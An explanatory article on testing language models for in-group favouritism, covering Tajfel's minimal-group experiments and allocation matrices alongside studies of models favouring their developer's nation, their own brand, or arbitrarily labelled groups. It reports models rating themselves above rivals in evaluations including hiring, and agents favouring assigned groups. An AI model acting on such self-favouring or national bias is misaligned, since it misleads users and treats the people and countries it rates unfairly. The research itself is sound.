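# Measuring In-Group Favouritism in Language Models with Tajfel's Minimal-Group Method

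## What would it mean for a language model to favour its own group?

In-group favouritism means treating or rating one's own group better than the facts about the groups warrant. Social psychologists have long studied it in people, most famously with Henri Tajfel's minimal-group experiment. Tajfel sorted people into meaningless groups and found that they still gave more to members of their own. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the leading large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and people everywhere use them. Researchers now ask whether these models favour the nation, language or culture of the companies that built them.

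In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested Qwen 2.5, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. They wrote 79 short accounts of clashes between two unnamed countries, then filled in the names with different pairs. In one account, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace, killing the crew. The aircraft's country claims a navigation error, but the other says the incursion was deliberate. Bladon and Bent asked the model which country had acted more justifiably, and also which had acted less justifiably. They based their main analysis on the 31 accounts where the answer usually flipped with the question, as it should if the model prefers one country. Qwen favoured China over all seven rivals: the United States, Japan, France, Australia, Canada, Indonesia and Venezuela.

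That could be favouritism, or it could be accurate if China really had the better case. Exchanging the names greatly weakens the second explanation, since both versions describe the same events, but doesn't rule it out, because someone could find one government's claim of a navigation error more believable than another's. Questions about actual conditions in a country need an outside standard. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, had six models fill in the questionnaire behind an expert index of press freedom, and the Chinese model DeepSeek put China nearly 20 points above the experts' score on a 100-point scale. Anyone who trusts the index will find it hard to defend DeepSeek's score as accurate.

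The remaining possibility is that the training text is skewed. Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), in *The silicon gaze*, put 20.3 million forced comparisons between places to ChatGPT, including which of two countries has smarter people. On that question almost all low-income countries ranked at the bottom, according to the University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026). Loyalty to America is an unlikely explanation for a ranking that follows wealth so closely. Kerche and colleagues point instead to centuries in which people in rich places wrote about themselves while people in poor places had few means to do so. Governments can also skew the text. *State media control influences large language models* reports that models are more favourable to a government in the languages of countries where the media are less free, regardless of who built the model.

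These explanations can all hold at once, and the same model can appear to favour or disfavour its own country depending on the comparison. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). DeepSeek rated Taiwan and Japan highest and put China near the bottom with Russia, yet it rated China higher than the American and French models did. They call bias measured within one model absolute and bias measured across models relative, so DeepSeek shows only a relative bias towards China.

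The cause of a model's bias matters to the people and companies it rates, because different causes need different remedies. The blog Boing Boing, in *Harvard: ChatGPT has a "foreign bias" on stock picks*, described a study in which ChatGPT was more optimistic about Chinese companies than DeepSeek was, the reverse of a home preference. ChatGPT's training text lacked much of the negative coverage in the Chinese press, and the extra optimism disappeared when the researchers supplied that coverage. Supplying more text might not remove a preference that developers had trained into a model on purpose. Bias can also affect people other than investors. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that models' preference for themselves and their makers also appeared when they evaluated job candidates. *Same question, different history* (2026) audits eleven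 models on 21 disputes over historical credit between claimants from different nations. A pupil who asks a model about one of these disputes may never learn that a rival claimant exists.

### In-groups, out-groups and ethnocentrism

An in-group is the group a judge belongs to or has been assigned to, and an out-group is any group the judge compares with it. William Graham Sumner used both words in *Folkways* (1906), and gave the name ethnocentrism to the outlook in which "one's own group is the center of everything" and everyone else is rated against it. His examples range from Greenlanders who supposed that Europeans had come to learn good manners from them to the great powers of his own day, each convinced that it led civilization. *Who Coined the Concept of Ethnocentrism?* traces the concept back several decades before Sumner, to Gumplowicz in 1879 among others, though textbooks often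 wrongly credit Sumner with it. For a language model, ethnocentrism means in-group favouritism where the group is a nation, people, language or culture, without the pride and contempt that Sumner included in the concept.

The most important part of that definition is the qualification about what the facts warrant, which psychologists often leave out. For example, *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), following Tajfel, describes intergroup bias as a tendency to favour in-group members because of a perceived group distinction. The omission is harmless when the groups are arbitrary, because no fact about them could justify giving one group more. But real nations differ in wealth, law and conduct, so a gap in their ratings may be accurate.

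Sumner also held that affection for one's own group and hostility to others arise from the same situation, in which war with outsiders brings peace within the group and each strengthens the other. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argued that the two attitudes are separable. In a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, Brewer and the psychologist Donald Campbell had found that almost every group rated itself above all the others on traits such as honesty and trustworthiness. If Sumner were right, the groups with the highest opinion of themselves should have kept the greatest social distance from outsiders, but the correlation was essentially zero. Brewer also cites laboratory evidence that people in minimal groups who favour their own when handing out rewards mostly stop doing so when handing out penalties. Affection and hostility can still be linked when one group sees another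 as a threat, and Brewer gives the example of Black South Africans' attitudes to Afrikaners.

A forced choice between China and the United States gives the same result whether Qwen favours China or disfavours the United States. Qwen's preference for China was far stronger against the United States, Japan and France than against Indonesia or Venezuela, a pattern that Bladon and Bent call "an anti-Western gradient dressed as pro-China". If Qwen only favoured China, its preference should be about equally strong against every other country, unless it also ranked those countries among themselves. Choices between pairs of countries that leave China out can help separate the two cases, as can ratings of each country on its own, on a scale with a neutral point like the one Chang and colleagues used.

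### What could count as a model's own group?

A language model has no nationality, so when researchers call a model Chinese or American, they mean the country of the organisation that developed it, as *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) explains. The developer's country doesn't by itself establish which group, if any, the model's outputs treat as its own. A tester has to choose that group, and there are three serious candidates.

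The simplest way to give a model a group is to put a label in the prompt, the text that a user or tester gives the model. For example, the tester writes that the model belongs to the blue group and that other participants belong to the blue or red group. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) put eight agents (running copies of a model, each with its own role) into two arbitrarily named groups and had them divide ten points between a member of each group. The label alone produced 6 to 9 points of favouritism, though much less when an agent could keep points for itself. A label is especially useful because the tester can swap it and see whether the favouritism changes with it, but it lasts only as long as the conversation.

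A second candidate is the nation, language or culture of the developer. The prompt need not mention this group membership, and any favour would have to come from training or from instructions that the developer adds. A tester cannot change which country a model such as Qwen comes from, so the nearest substitute is to compare models from different countries. *PowerBench* (2026) states that if models favoured their developer's country, American and Chinese models should lean in opposite directions.

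Nation, language and culture also do not correspond exactly. According to Chang and colleagues, the web crawl from which DeepSeek drew its text is 46 percent English and less than 6 percent Chinese. Chinese is written in simplified characters in mainland China and in traditional ones in Taiwan and Hong Kong, so a model that favoured Chinese text would not necessarily favour the People's Republic.

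A model's group could also be the model itself, together with the company that made it. Lehr and colleagues gave models lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and had them write one of two names, such as GPT or Claude, after each word. On its public website, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, favoured GPT over Claude in about 90 percent of these pairings. Through OpenAI's programming interface, the figure was 51 percent, which is chance. The likely reason is that the website has a system prompt, a standing instruction placed by the operator before the conversation, that identifies the model as ChatGPT, while the interface had no such instruction. When the researchers added one line identifying the model as ChatGPT, the figure rose to 91 percent. It fell below 1 percent when the line identified the model as Claude instead.

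So the preference followed the name in the prompt, not the true maker, which makes this candidate look more like the blue-group label than one might have guessed. This is also a reason not to assume that a model tested without a system prompt has any usable information about who built it. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* uses a broader division, with AI agents in one group and humans in the other.

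None of these candidates requires a model to feel anything. The claim under test is that a model's answer changes by more than the facts justify when only the group in the question changes. A lending formula that adds points for one postcode favours that postcode without having any feelings about it. Researchers in the field mostly take this view. Chang and colleagues say they are not suggesting that their ratings reflect human attitudes, and Lehr and colleagues treat their models as non-sentient throughout.

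### How testers measure a preference

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It learns to do this in pretraining, when the developer adjusts it on a vast body of text until it predicts well. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. In post-training, the developer trains the base model to behave as an assistant, typically using example answers and people's judgements of which answers are better. A bias towards one country could enter at either stage, and researchers can sometimes tell which by testing the model before and after post-training.

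The answers users see depend on more than training. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* points out that companies may add system instructions or safety filters that outsiders cannot see. A test through a company's interface therefore measures the deployed product, not the trained model alone.

A language model writes an answer by drawing tokens one at a time according to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token. This setting can distort a test. Suppose a model gives the answer "China" a probability of 55 percent and "United States" 45 percent. At temperature 1, repeated asking will produce roughly that split. At temperature 0.1, the same slight preference produces a split of 88 to 12.

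Bladon and Bent avoided the problem by reading the probabilities directly. They could do this because the developers of the models they studied had published the files needed to run them. ChatGPT's files are not public, so Kerche and colleagues had to infer its leanings from millions of answers.

Probabilities are usually compared as log-odds, the natural logarithm of one option's probability minus that of the other:

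log-odds for China = log P(China) − log P(rival)

| Log-odds for China | Odds | Chance of choosing China |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 to 2.7 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| +1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| +3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Log-odds also make it easy to correct for a model's habit of picking whichever option comes first. If China scores +1.5 when listed first and +0.5 when listed second, the average of +1 is the lean towards China, and the remaining half point in each direction is the effect of position.

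On this scale, Qwen's preference for China was +4.34 over the United States, or about 77 to 1, and +0.78 over Indonesia, or about 2 to 1. It averaged +2.91 across all seven comparisons. The base version scored −0.15, which Bladon and Bent could not distinguish from neutral, so they conclude that post-training introduced the preference. They acknowledge that a base model might have preferences that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal.

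Models can also refuse to answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that, in a minimal-group task, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B refused to divide resources by group in 23.8 percent of runs when it had no assigned personality and in about 2 percent when it had one. Refusals can bias the remaining answers. If a model answers questions critical of foreign governments but refuses questions critical of its developer's government, the average over its answers omits the cases that would show the difference.

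Bladon and Bent tried to reduce refusals by adding a neutral sentence saying that both sides had valid perspectives. Even so, when they questioned the French model Mistral in English, it put only 9 percent of its probability on the two permitted answers, so its English scores reflect only a small part of its behaviour. *PowerBench* instead counts refusals as the result, checking whether a model declines more often when a request would reduce one country's power than when it would reduce another's.

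## How did Tajfel's minimal-group experiments work, and what do they show?

When Henri Tajfel began this work, a leading explanation of hostility between groups was that they wanted something only one of them could have. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif had shown this at boys' holiday camps, where he put friends on opposing teams in a contest that one team had to lose, and the friendships soon broke down. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, accepted Sherif's evidence but argued that hostility does not always require a conflict of interests.

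Tajfel planned to start with groups that had nothing but a name, then gradually make them more meaningful to find the point at which people began to discriminate. He intended the name-only groups as a baseline, but the boys in his first experiments already favoured their own group. He described the result in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970) and more fully in a 1971 paper with Billig, Bundy and Flament.

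### The procedure, and what each part rules out

The first experiment used 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from one school in Bristol, in groups of eight. They belonged to the same year and school house (Age of the Sage, *Henri Tajfel, experiments*), so they already knew one another to some extent. The researchers showed them clusters of dots and asked each boy to estimate the number. They then told him privately that he was an overestimator or an underestimator, but they had assigned these labels at random (Hornsey, 2008, *Social identity theory*). A later experiment used 48 boys (Neeson, *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*), who saw slides of paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. Each boy said which painter he preferred and then learned that he was in the Klee group or the Kandinsky group, which the researchers had again assigned at random.

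Each boy then worked alone through a booklet. Each page identified two other boys by code number and group, such as member 72 of the Klee group and member 47 of the Kandinsky group, and listed pairs of point awards, with one award in each pair for each boy. He had to choose one pair. The points were worth real money, and at the end each boy would collect what the others had awarded him.

Most details of this procedure remove some ordinary reason for treating people differently. Because chance decided the labels, the two groups did not differ on average in need, merit or anything else that could justify an unequal award. The groups were minutes old, so they had no history of grievance. The boys were schoolmates, but each learned only his own label, and code numbers hid who the recipients were, so he could not reward a friend or act on a grudge. Neither group ever met as a group, so neither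 could develop leaders or customs. The boy making the awards was never one of the two recipients on a page, so he could not award money to himself.

Each boy could still benefit indirectly, because the money he received depended on how the other boys filled in their booklets. A rival explanation of the results is based on this possibility.

The pretexts allow another explanation. A boy in the Klee group believed that he shared a taste with its other members, and people may favour those who resemble them. Tajfel and his colleagues used pretexts because Rabbie and Horwitz had reported two years earlier that they found no bias between groups that had nothing in common but a colour. Hong and Ratner (2021) note in *Minimal but Not Meaningless* that the 1971 paper compared expecting bias from purely random groups to expecting it from passengers on opposite benches of a train compartment. Billig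 and Tajfel nevertheless tried openly random groups in 1973, and people still favoured their own.

In describing that experiment, Tajfel and Turner stress that grouping people by chance produced more discrimination than telling them who shared their tastes without grouping them, while Hong and Ratner stress that the effect was much weaker than with the original pretexts. Both can be right if a supposed shared taste strengthens the effect but is not necessary for it.

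### How an allocation matrix separates motives

If a boy divided ten points and gave seven to his own side, he would show favouritism, but we could not tell whether he wanted his side to have a lot or to have more than the other side. Tajfel's allocation matrices separate these two motives. Blank (2003), *Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, sets out the widely used matrix below in full. Participants see only the two rows of awards. The rows for the lead and the total are added here.

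| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group member gets | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Out-group member gets | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| In-group's lead | +6 | +5 | +4 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |
| Total | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 26 | 29 | 32 | 35 | 38 | 41 | 44 |

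Column 13 gives the most money to everyone (maximum joint profit), with 44 points between the two recipients, and also the most to the in-group (maximum in-group profit), with 19. Someone who wants the in-group to be as far ahead as possible (maximum difference) should choose column 1, where it leads by 6 points. But the in-group then gets 12 fewer points than in column 13, and the two recipients together get 36 fewer. Someone who wants to be fair should choose column 7.

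A single answer on this sheet is hard to interpret, because a person who chooses column 4 might want the in-group to have a lead or might tend to choose towards the left. The experimenter therefore gives the same person the same numbers with the groups exchanged, so that the in-group member gets the lower row, from 1 to 25, and the out-group member gets the upper row, from 7 to 19. Column 13 now satisfies every selfish or generous motive, because it gives the in-group its highest award (25) and its biggest lead (6), and also gives the highest total (44).

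A pull score compares the two answers. Count how many steps from the left end the person chose, from 0 to 12. Call the count *a* on the sheet where the motives agree and *b* on the sheet where they conflict. Then

pull of maximum difference = *a* − *b*

pull of profit = *a* − (12 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − 12

In Blank's worked example, a person chooses 21 points for the in-group and 17 for the out-group when the motives agree, which is ten steps from the left. When the motives conflict, the same person chooses 10 for the in-group and 7 for the out-group, which is three steps from the left. The pull of maximum difference is 10 − 3 = 7 and the pull of profit is 10 + 3 − 12 = 1, so wanting to be ahead influenced this person far more than wanting points.

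| What the person wants | *a* | *b* | Pull of maximum difference | Pull of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggest lead for the in-group | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Most points, for the in-group or for both | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Equal shares | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank's example | 10 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Biggest lead for the out-group | 0 | 12 | −12 | 0 |

The pull of maximum difference is zero whenever *a* equals *b*, which means a person picks the same column after the groups are exchanged. Someone who ignores the labels scores zero, whatever they think about totals or equality, so the score is a fairly clean measure of whether the labels matter.

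Blank calculates fairness indirectly, by subtracting the sizes of both pulls from the 12 available points, which gives 12 − 7 − 1 = 4 in the example. Blank acknowledges a drawback of this method, which is that a person who picks columns at random will look fair because their choices land in the middle on average.

The matrix also cannot separate profit for the in-group from profit for everyone, because both motives lead to column 13 on both sheets. Researchers use other matrices for that, such as one in Lemyre and Smith's *Intergroup Discrimination and Self-Esteem in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (1985), which runs from 19 points for the in-group and 1 for the out-group to 7 for the in-group and 25 for the out-group. The left end gives the in-group both the most points and the biggest lead, but the right end gives the highest total, 32 instead of 20, so both kinds of favouritism conflict with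 joint profit. According to Ramsey's slides, *Group bias and discrimination*, researchers are interested in three comparisons: favouritism against joint profit, maximum difference against profit, and favouritism against parity. Bornstein and colleagues argued in print with John Turner in 1983 about how cleanly any set of matrices isolates the motives, and they did not resolve the question.

### How much did people favour their own group?

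The clearest original result comes from a matrix in which each column split 23 points between an in-group member and an out-group member, ranging from 18 and 5 to 5 and 18. *Prejudice* (Brown, 2011) reports that more than 70 percent of the boys made choices that favoured their own group, and that the average choice lay between 14 to 9 and 13 to 10. The in-group therefore got between 57 and 61 percent of the points, which is clearly more than half but closer to an even split than to the most lopsided one available.

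The boys divided the points about equally when the two recipients belonged to the same group, according to a psychology textbook from the American college CNM. This shows that the boys did not generally prefer unequal awards.

The experiments became famous for a result from the 13-column matrix in the table above. On the sheet where the motives conflict, the average choice fell between column 6, which gives the in-group recipient 12 points and the out-group recipient 11, and column 7, which gives each 13. Brown points out that the in-group recipient thereby got 6 or 7 points fewer than the 19 they could have received, and that the out-group recipient got fewer still. Brown, like Tajfel, takes this as evidence that people will sacrifice their own group's gain to get more than the other group.

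That is true, but the sacrifice is easy to overstate. A boy who cared only about equality would choose column 7 and would also give up 6 points. On average, the boys gave up less than one point beyond that, and only this extra part put their own side ahead. A better reading is that six more points for their own side hardly tempted the boys when the other side would have got twelve more. They may have wanted to win or wanted equal shares, or some may have wanted one and some the other.

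Blank's own experiment suggests the last of these. Blank worked out the strongest pull for each of 32 participants, counting a tie as half a person for each motive. The strongest pull was fairness for 15.5 participants, a lead for the in-group for 7, the lowest total for 6.5, a lead for the out-group for 2, and the highest total for 1. The average pull of maximum difference was positive but too small to distinguish from zero, even though about a fifth of the participants were strongly committed to it. Blank calls this sort of pattern fairly typical, with many people at or near equal shares and a sizeable minority at the extreme.

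The 6.5 participants who seemed to want the lowest total are hard to explain. A habit of choosing towards the left would give the same score on the sheets as printed here, so an experimenter who wants to rule out this habit has to reverse the column order as well as exchange the groups.

Platow, McClintock and Liebrand (1990), in *Predicting intergroup fairness and ingroup bias in the minimal group paradigm*, likewise noted that earlier work had stressed bias, although people also show fairness. Tajfel and Turner agree that fairness is an influential strategy. They also report that people chose lower totals when dividing money between two out-group members than between two members of their own group, even though giving the out-group pair more would have cost the in-group nothing.

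Lemyre and Smith found a clearer pattern among 18 Canadian students they had openly assigned to a group by chance. On the matrix that sets favouritism against the common good, the pull of favouritism was between 1.4 and 4.9 on the scale that runs up to 12. The pull of profit against maximum difference was negative. However, every student they put in a group was in Group Red, with Group Blue as the out-group, so a liking for the colour red would have produced the same favouritism.

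### Ratings and penalties

Rabbie and Horwitz's earlier experiment measured favouritism through ratings rather than the division of money. They randomly divided Dutch schoolchildren who did not know one another into green and blue groups of four, supposedly for administrative reasons. For some of the children, a coin toss then decided which group got new transistor radios. When the children rated one another, those whose group had won or lost the toss rated their own group more favourably, while those who shared only a colour showed no apparent bias. Rabbie and Horwitz concluded that a label alone did not produce favouritism, but they withdrew this conclusion after a follow-up with more children in the colour-only condition found a small difference that the first study had missed. Brown describes this as the first evidence that a nearly meaningless category could change how people judge real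 peers.

Group names are also most likely to distort results when the measure is a rating. Hong and Ratner randomly labelled participants overestimators or underestimators and told them that the tendency had nothing to do with personality. The participants sorted faces into the two categories, and the researchers used their choices to generate a picture of how they imagined a face from each group. Other people, who knew nothing about the groups, then rated these pictures on 13 traits. They rated the in-group's face more favourably, as expected. But the faces differed more between overestimators and underestimators than between in-group and out-group. Hong and Ratner suggest that an overestimator may sound confident or optimistic, and an underestimator cautious or timid.

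The names Klee and Kandinsky mattered less than group membership. They had no detectable effect when participants divided resources and rated traits directly, whereas overestimator and underestimator still did. Participants favoured their in-group throughout. Experimenters can cancel out the meaning of a name by giving each name to half of the participants, but Hong and Ratner complain that many researchers do not report whether they did this.

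Studies disagree about whether people favour their own group less when they hand out penalties than when they hand out rewards. Brewer claims that favouritism mostly disappears with penalties, a pattern called the positive-negative asymmetry effect. But Tajfel and his colleagues reported in 1971 that the boys favoured their own group when distributing both rewards and penalties. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, summarises a 2017 meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton, which found that a few studies confirm the asymmetry and others find no such pattern. It therefore makes sense to test rewards and penalties separately, but a weak effect on penalties has not been established in people.

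### Why do people favour a meaningless group?

Brown offers the simplest explanation. Participants learn nothing about each other from code numbers, so they use the groups, the only other information they have, to make sense of a strange task. When people use categories, they tend to exaggerate the differences between them. In an experiment by Doise and colleagues, schoolchildren ticked adjectives to describe photographs of three boys and then three girls. Some knew from the start that they would see both sexes. They described the boys and the girls as more different from each other, and the photographed children of the same sex as more alike, than those who did not know. Brown's explanation accounts for why people would treat two groups differently, but not why they would treat their own group better.

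Tajfel and Turner's social identity theory explains why people favour their own group. Part of how people see themselves comes from the groups they belong to, and people want to think well of themselves. A group looks good or bad only in comparison with other groups, so people try to make theirs come out ahead. In the experiments, points were the only means of comparison, which would explain why participants cared more about their group's lead than about the total number of points. Tajfel and Turner call this social competition, as distinct from competition over things that people want for their own sake.

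Turner tested the idea by having participants divide rewards between themselves and an anonymous person. They kept relatively less for themselves when the other person was in their group, even though the group was as arbitrary as Tajfel's. In another experiment, Turner had groups of three male students discuss a topic and then rate their own and another group's work. Arts students, who thought verbal intelligence was important for them, were more biased than science students, who did not. The theory predicts this, though arts and science students may also differ in other ways.

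If favouritism serves self-esteem, people who have had the chance to discriminate should feel better about themselves. Oakes and Turner found in 1980 that they did, but they compared people who made decisions about rewards with people who read a newspaper article, so the difference could have arisen because the rewards task was more interesting. To separate these explanations, Lemyre and Smith gave 135 students one of eight versions of the experiment. Among students assigned to a group, those who had divided points between the groups reported higher self-esteem than those who had not yet done so. Among students without a group, those who had divided points between two individuals reported lower self-esteem than those who had not.

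In other versions, students had to divide points within a single group or divide them fairly. The results supported the conclusion that discrimination, rather than just finishing a task, accounted for the recovery in self-esteem. Lemyre and Smith suspect that being put in an arbitrary group is slightly threatening and that discriminating restores self-esteem. This explanation fits social identity theory, but it suggests that people discriminate to recover from a threat rather than to feel superior.

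Perreault and Bourhis (1999) report in *Ethnocentrism, Social Identification, and Discrimination* that people who identify strongly with their temporary group discriminate more than people who identify weakly with it.

A newer finding is harder for the theory to explain. Eliane Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, found that people treated others unequally even when nobody had divided them into groups. According to Open Forum's *Heads or tails we hate you*, a difference between individuals was enough, even one as random as the result of a coin flip. Billig and Tajfel's 1973 comparison suggests that groups still add quite a lot, but part of what psychologists have credited to group membership may be a preference for people who are like oneself in some trivial way. To find out how much, an experiment needs a condition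 in which recipients match or differ from the participant but belong to no group.

In Tajfel's procedure, each participant receives what others choose to give, so participants may favour their own group because they expect its members to look after one another and want to do their part. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues tested this explanation. Karp, Jin, Yamagishi and Shinotsuka (1993), in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, told some participants that the experimenter would pay them a fixed sum, so their payment no longer depended on other participants. These participants did not favour their group. Yamagishi and Mifune (2008), in *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?*, let people share money with a stranger who could not respond. Givers favoured members of their own group when both people knew each other's group, but not when the recipient did not know the giver's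 group.

These results are strong because changing one thing removes the effect. Expected reciprocity explains the choices on Tajfel's 13-column matrix less well. Someone who helps fellow members in the hope of being helped in return should give them 19 points, not 12 or 13. Adding a separate wish for fairness to the theory would bring the predicted average back towards the middle. But that would not easily explain the sizeable minority in Blank's experiment who chose the extreme, giving their own side close to the minimum in order to be ahead.

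Tajfel first explained the bias as conformity to a norm. Life in a competitive society teaches people to side with their own group, and the boys applied this rule even where it had no point. Tajfel later abandoned the explanation as uninteresting, because a norm can be invoked after the fact to explain almost any result. The explanation can still be tested, however, because it implies that reminding people of different norms should change what they do. According to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, Pechar and Kranton's review found that the bias increased in experiments that prompted people to think about loyalty or competition and decreased in those that emphasised equality. Dunham (2018), in *Mere Membership*, argues that the bias appears too early in childhood to result from rich social learning. The two positions are compatible if children start with a simple preference that norms later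 strengthen or restrain.

Participants may have done what they thought the experimenter wanted, which would be the most deflating explanation of the results. Psychologists call the cues that suggest a desired answer demand characteristics. Gerard and Hoyt argued in 1974 that by mentioning groups on every page, Tajfel had practically told the boys to use them. Hong and Ratner make the related point that people in conversation assume a speaker mentions only what is relevant, so a participant who hears about two groups will look for a reason they matter.

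Tajfel and Turner replied to this objection by citing interviews after the experiments, in which only a tiny minority of participants had any idea of the hypothesis, and even those did not always conform to it. This weakens the objection, but people can respond to a hint without being able to describe it afterwards. Tajfel and Turner also argued that the objection doesn't explain why a hint would lead people to compete rather than share fairly or cooperate to get as much money as possible from the experimenter. If the hint reliably led them to compete, competition between groups must be remarkably easy to trigger, and the objection doesn't explain why.

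This is a reasonable answer for a psychologist who wants to know why people discriminate. It is much less satisfactory for anyone who wants to use the matrices to measure a preference, because someone who acts on a hint may not prefer their own group. The problem is worse for a language model that has been trained on descriptions of the experiment.

No single explanation accounts for all the results. The fixed-payment result is the best evidence that expectations about others matter, and the best evidence that comparison matters is that some people give up points to get a lead over the other group. A high pull score therefore shows that the labels changed someone's choices, but it doesn't identify the motive.

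### How firm is the effect?

According to Brown, researchers had replicated the basic result more than 20 times in several countries by the early 1980s. More recently, Hong and Ratner's experiments found it in how participants imagined group members' faces, evaluated them, rated their traits and allocated resources to them.

The effect is modest. *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined experiments in which people could give something up to benefit others, and found an average effect of *d* = 0.32. Here *d* is the gap between two averages, measured in units of the spread between individuals. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that a random person dealing with an in-group member will be more cooperative than a random person dealing with an out-group member about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if group membership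 made no difference.

Their figures are also relevant to the argument over reciprocity. The effect was 0.42 when the outcome depended on what both people did, and 0.19 when one person decided how much to give. So expecting something in return increases favouritism considerably, but some remains without it. The analysis mixed real groups with artificial ones and did not concentrate on Tajfel's matrices, so these numbers are only a rough guide to what a minimal-group experiment should find.

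Several changes to the procedure alter the result. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, citing Pechar and Kranton's review, report that people discriminate more when they believe they chose their group or when its members share a common fate. The number of groups may matter too. In *The minimal group paradigm*, Hartstone and Augoustinos (1995) sorted people into three groups instead of two and found no discrimination, perhaps because three groups do not suggest an us-against-them contest. They called the study preliminary and noted that people in the real world discriminate against several out-groups at once.

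Overlapping groups can also weaken the bias. Deschamps and Doise seated boys and girls around a table to play games, and each sex thought it had done better than the other. This bias disappeared when the experimenter gave red pens to half of the boys and half of the girls and blue pens to the rest, and casually remarked that there was now a red group and a blue group. Brown warns against expecting such a strong effect outside the laboratory. Cantonese children in Hong Kong, asked how much they would like imaginary children, cared most about whether the child was of their own sex, and liked Cantonese children of the opposite sex no better than Indian children of their own. In a study of Muslims and Hindus in Bangladesh, religion mattered more than nationality or language.

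Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, citing Pechar and Kranton, note that most of the evidence comes from white, middle-class university students in rich countries. Comparisons between cultures suggest that this limitation matters. Falk and colleagues (2014) found a stronger bias among participants in the United States than in Japan, but the two countries differ in too many ways to tell why. Rahal and Spuntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, found favouritism in all 20 countries, but to different degrees. Individualism and signs of uncertainty in a society, such as how effective its government is, helped predict how much people favoured their own group, though sometimes in the opposite direction to what earlier theories had implied.

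There is therefore no single human score to compare a person or a machine against. A pull score that is ordinary in one country might be high in another.

Psychologists have been slow to test whether people who favour a meaningless group also favour their nation. Yang, Schulz and colleagues set out to test this across many societies in *Large-scale cross-societal examination of real- and minimal-group biases*. Their plan, described in the Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008*, compares bias towards an arbitrary group with bias towards a first cousin and towards a fellow national. If the biases were unrelated, the matrices would still measure how people treat arbitrary groups, but would do little to predict who is ethnocentric.

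## Do language models favour a group they have been arbitrarily assigned to?

Most models tested so far favour a group they have been arbitrarily assigned to, at least when they give up nothing by doing so, but three of the newest do not. The most informative evidence comes from *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (October 2026), for which Yujiao Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. The behaviour a model had seen from other agents often influenced it more than its group label did, and could even make it favour the other group.

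Chen put eight agents in each "society" and split them into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. The names changed between societies so that a preference for one colour would not look like favouritism. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. By the end, each agent had a log of about thirty events showing what it had given, what it had received and from whom. Each agent then made a series of one-off decisions, and Chen varied whether it could see the log and the group labels.

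### What the label adds

Chen scores favouritism as the points an agent gives the in-group recipient minus the points it gives the out-group recipient. Giving 8 and 2 scores 6, an even split scores 0, and a negative score favours the other group. An agent might give one recipient more even when it cannot see any labels, so Chen subtracts that difference:

label effect = favouritism with labels shown − favouritism with labels hidden

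The agent sees no history in either case. If it averages 6.5 with labels and 0.5 without them, the label effect is 6. A second subtraction gives the effect of experience:

history effect = favouritism with labels and history − favouritism with labels only

The task had two versions. In the first, the prompt specifies that the points go to the two recipients and that the agent gets nothing either way. This resembles Tajfel's procedure. In the second, the agent can also keep points, so it loses every point it gives away. Chen found no earlier minimal-group study of language models in which the agent had to give up anything to be generous.

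In the costless version, twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points. Among those twelve, the effect ranged from 3.8 for GPT-4o to 9.6 for GPT-5.6 Terra, which gave nearly everything to its own group. The median was about 6, equivalent to a split of 8 to 2. The average gap among Tajfel's boys was between 1.3 and 2.2 points on the same scale, so a typical model of the twelve favoured a meaningless group roughly three to five times as strongly as the boys did.

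When agents could keep points, the label effect fell in all twelve models, to a median of about 2. Chen also changed the prompt in which they could not, one phrase at a time. With the original wording, agents gave all ten points to one recipient more than half the time. Deleting only the statement that the agent would receive nothing cut this to a quarter. Chen's explanation is that a free choice between two labelled recipients invites the model to act out its group membership. That seems plausible, because the prompt rules out self-interest and leaves the model little except the labels to respond to.

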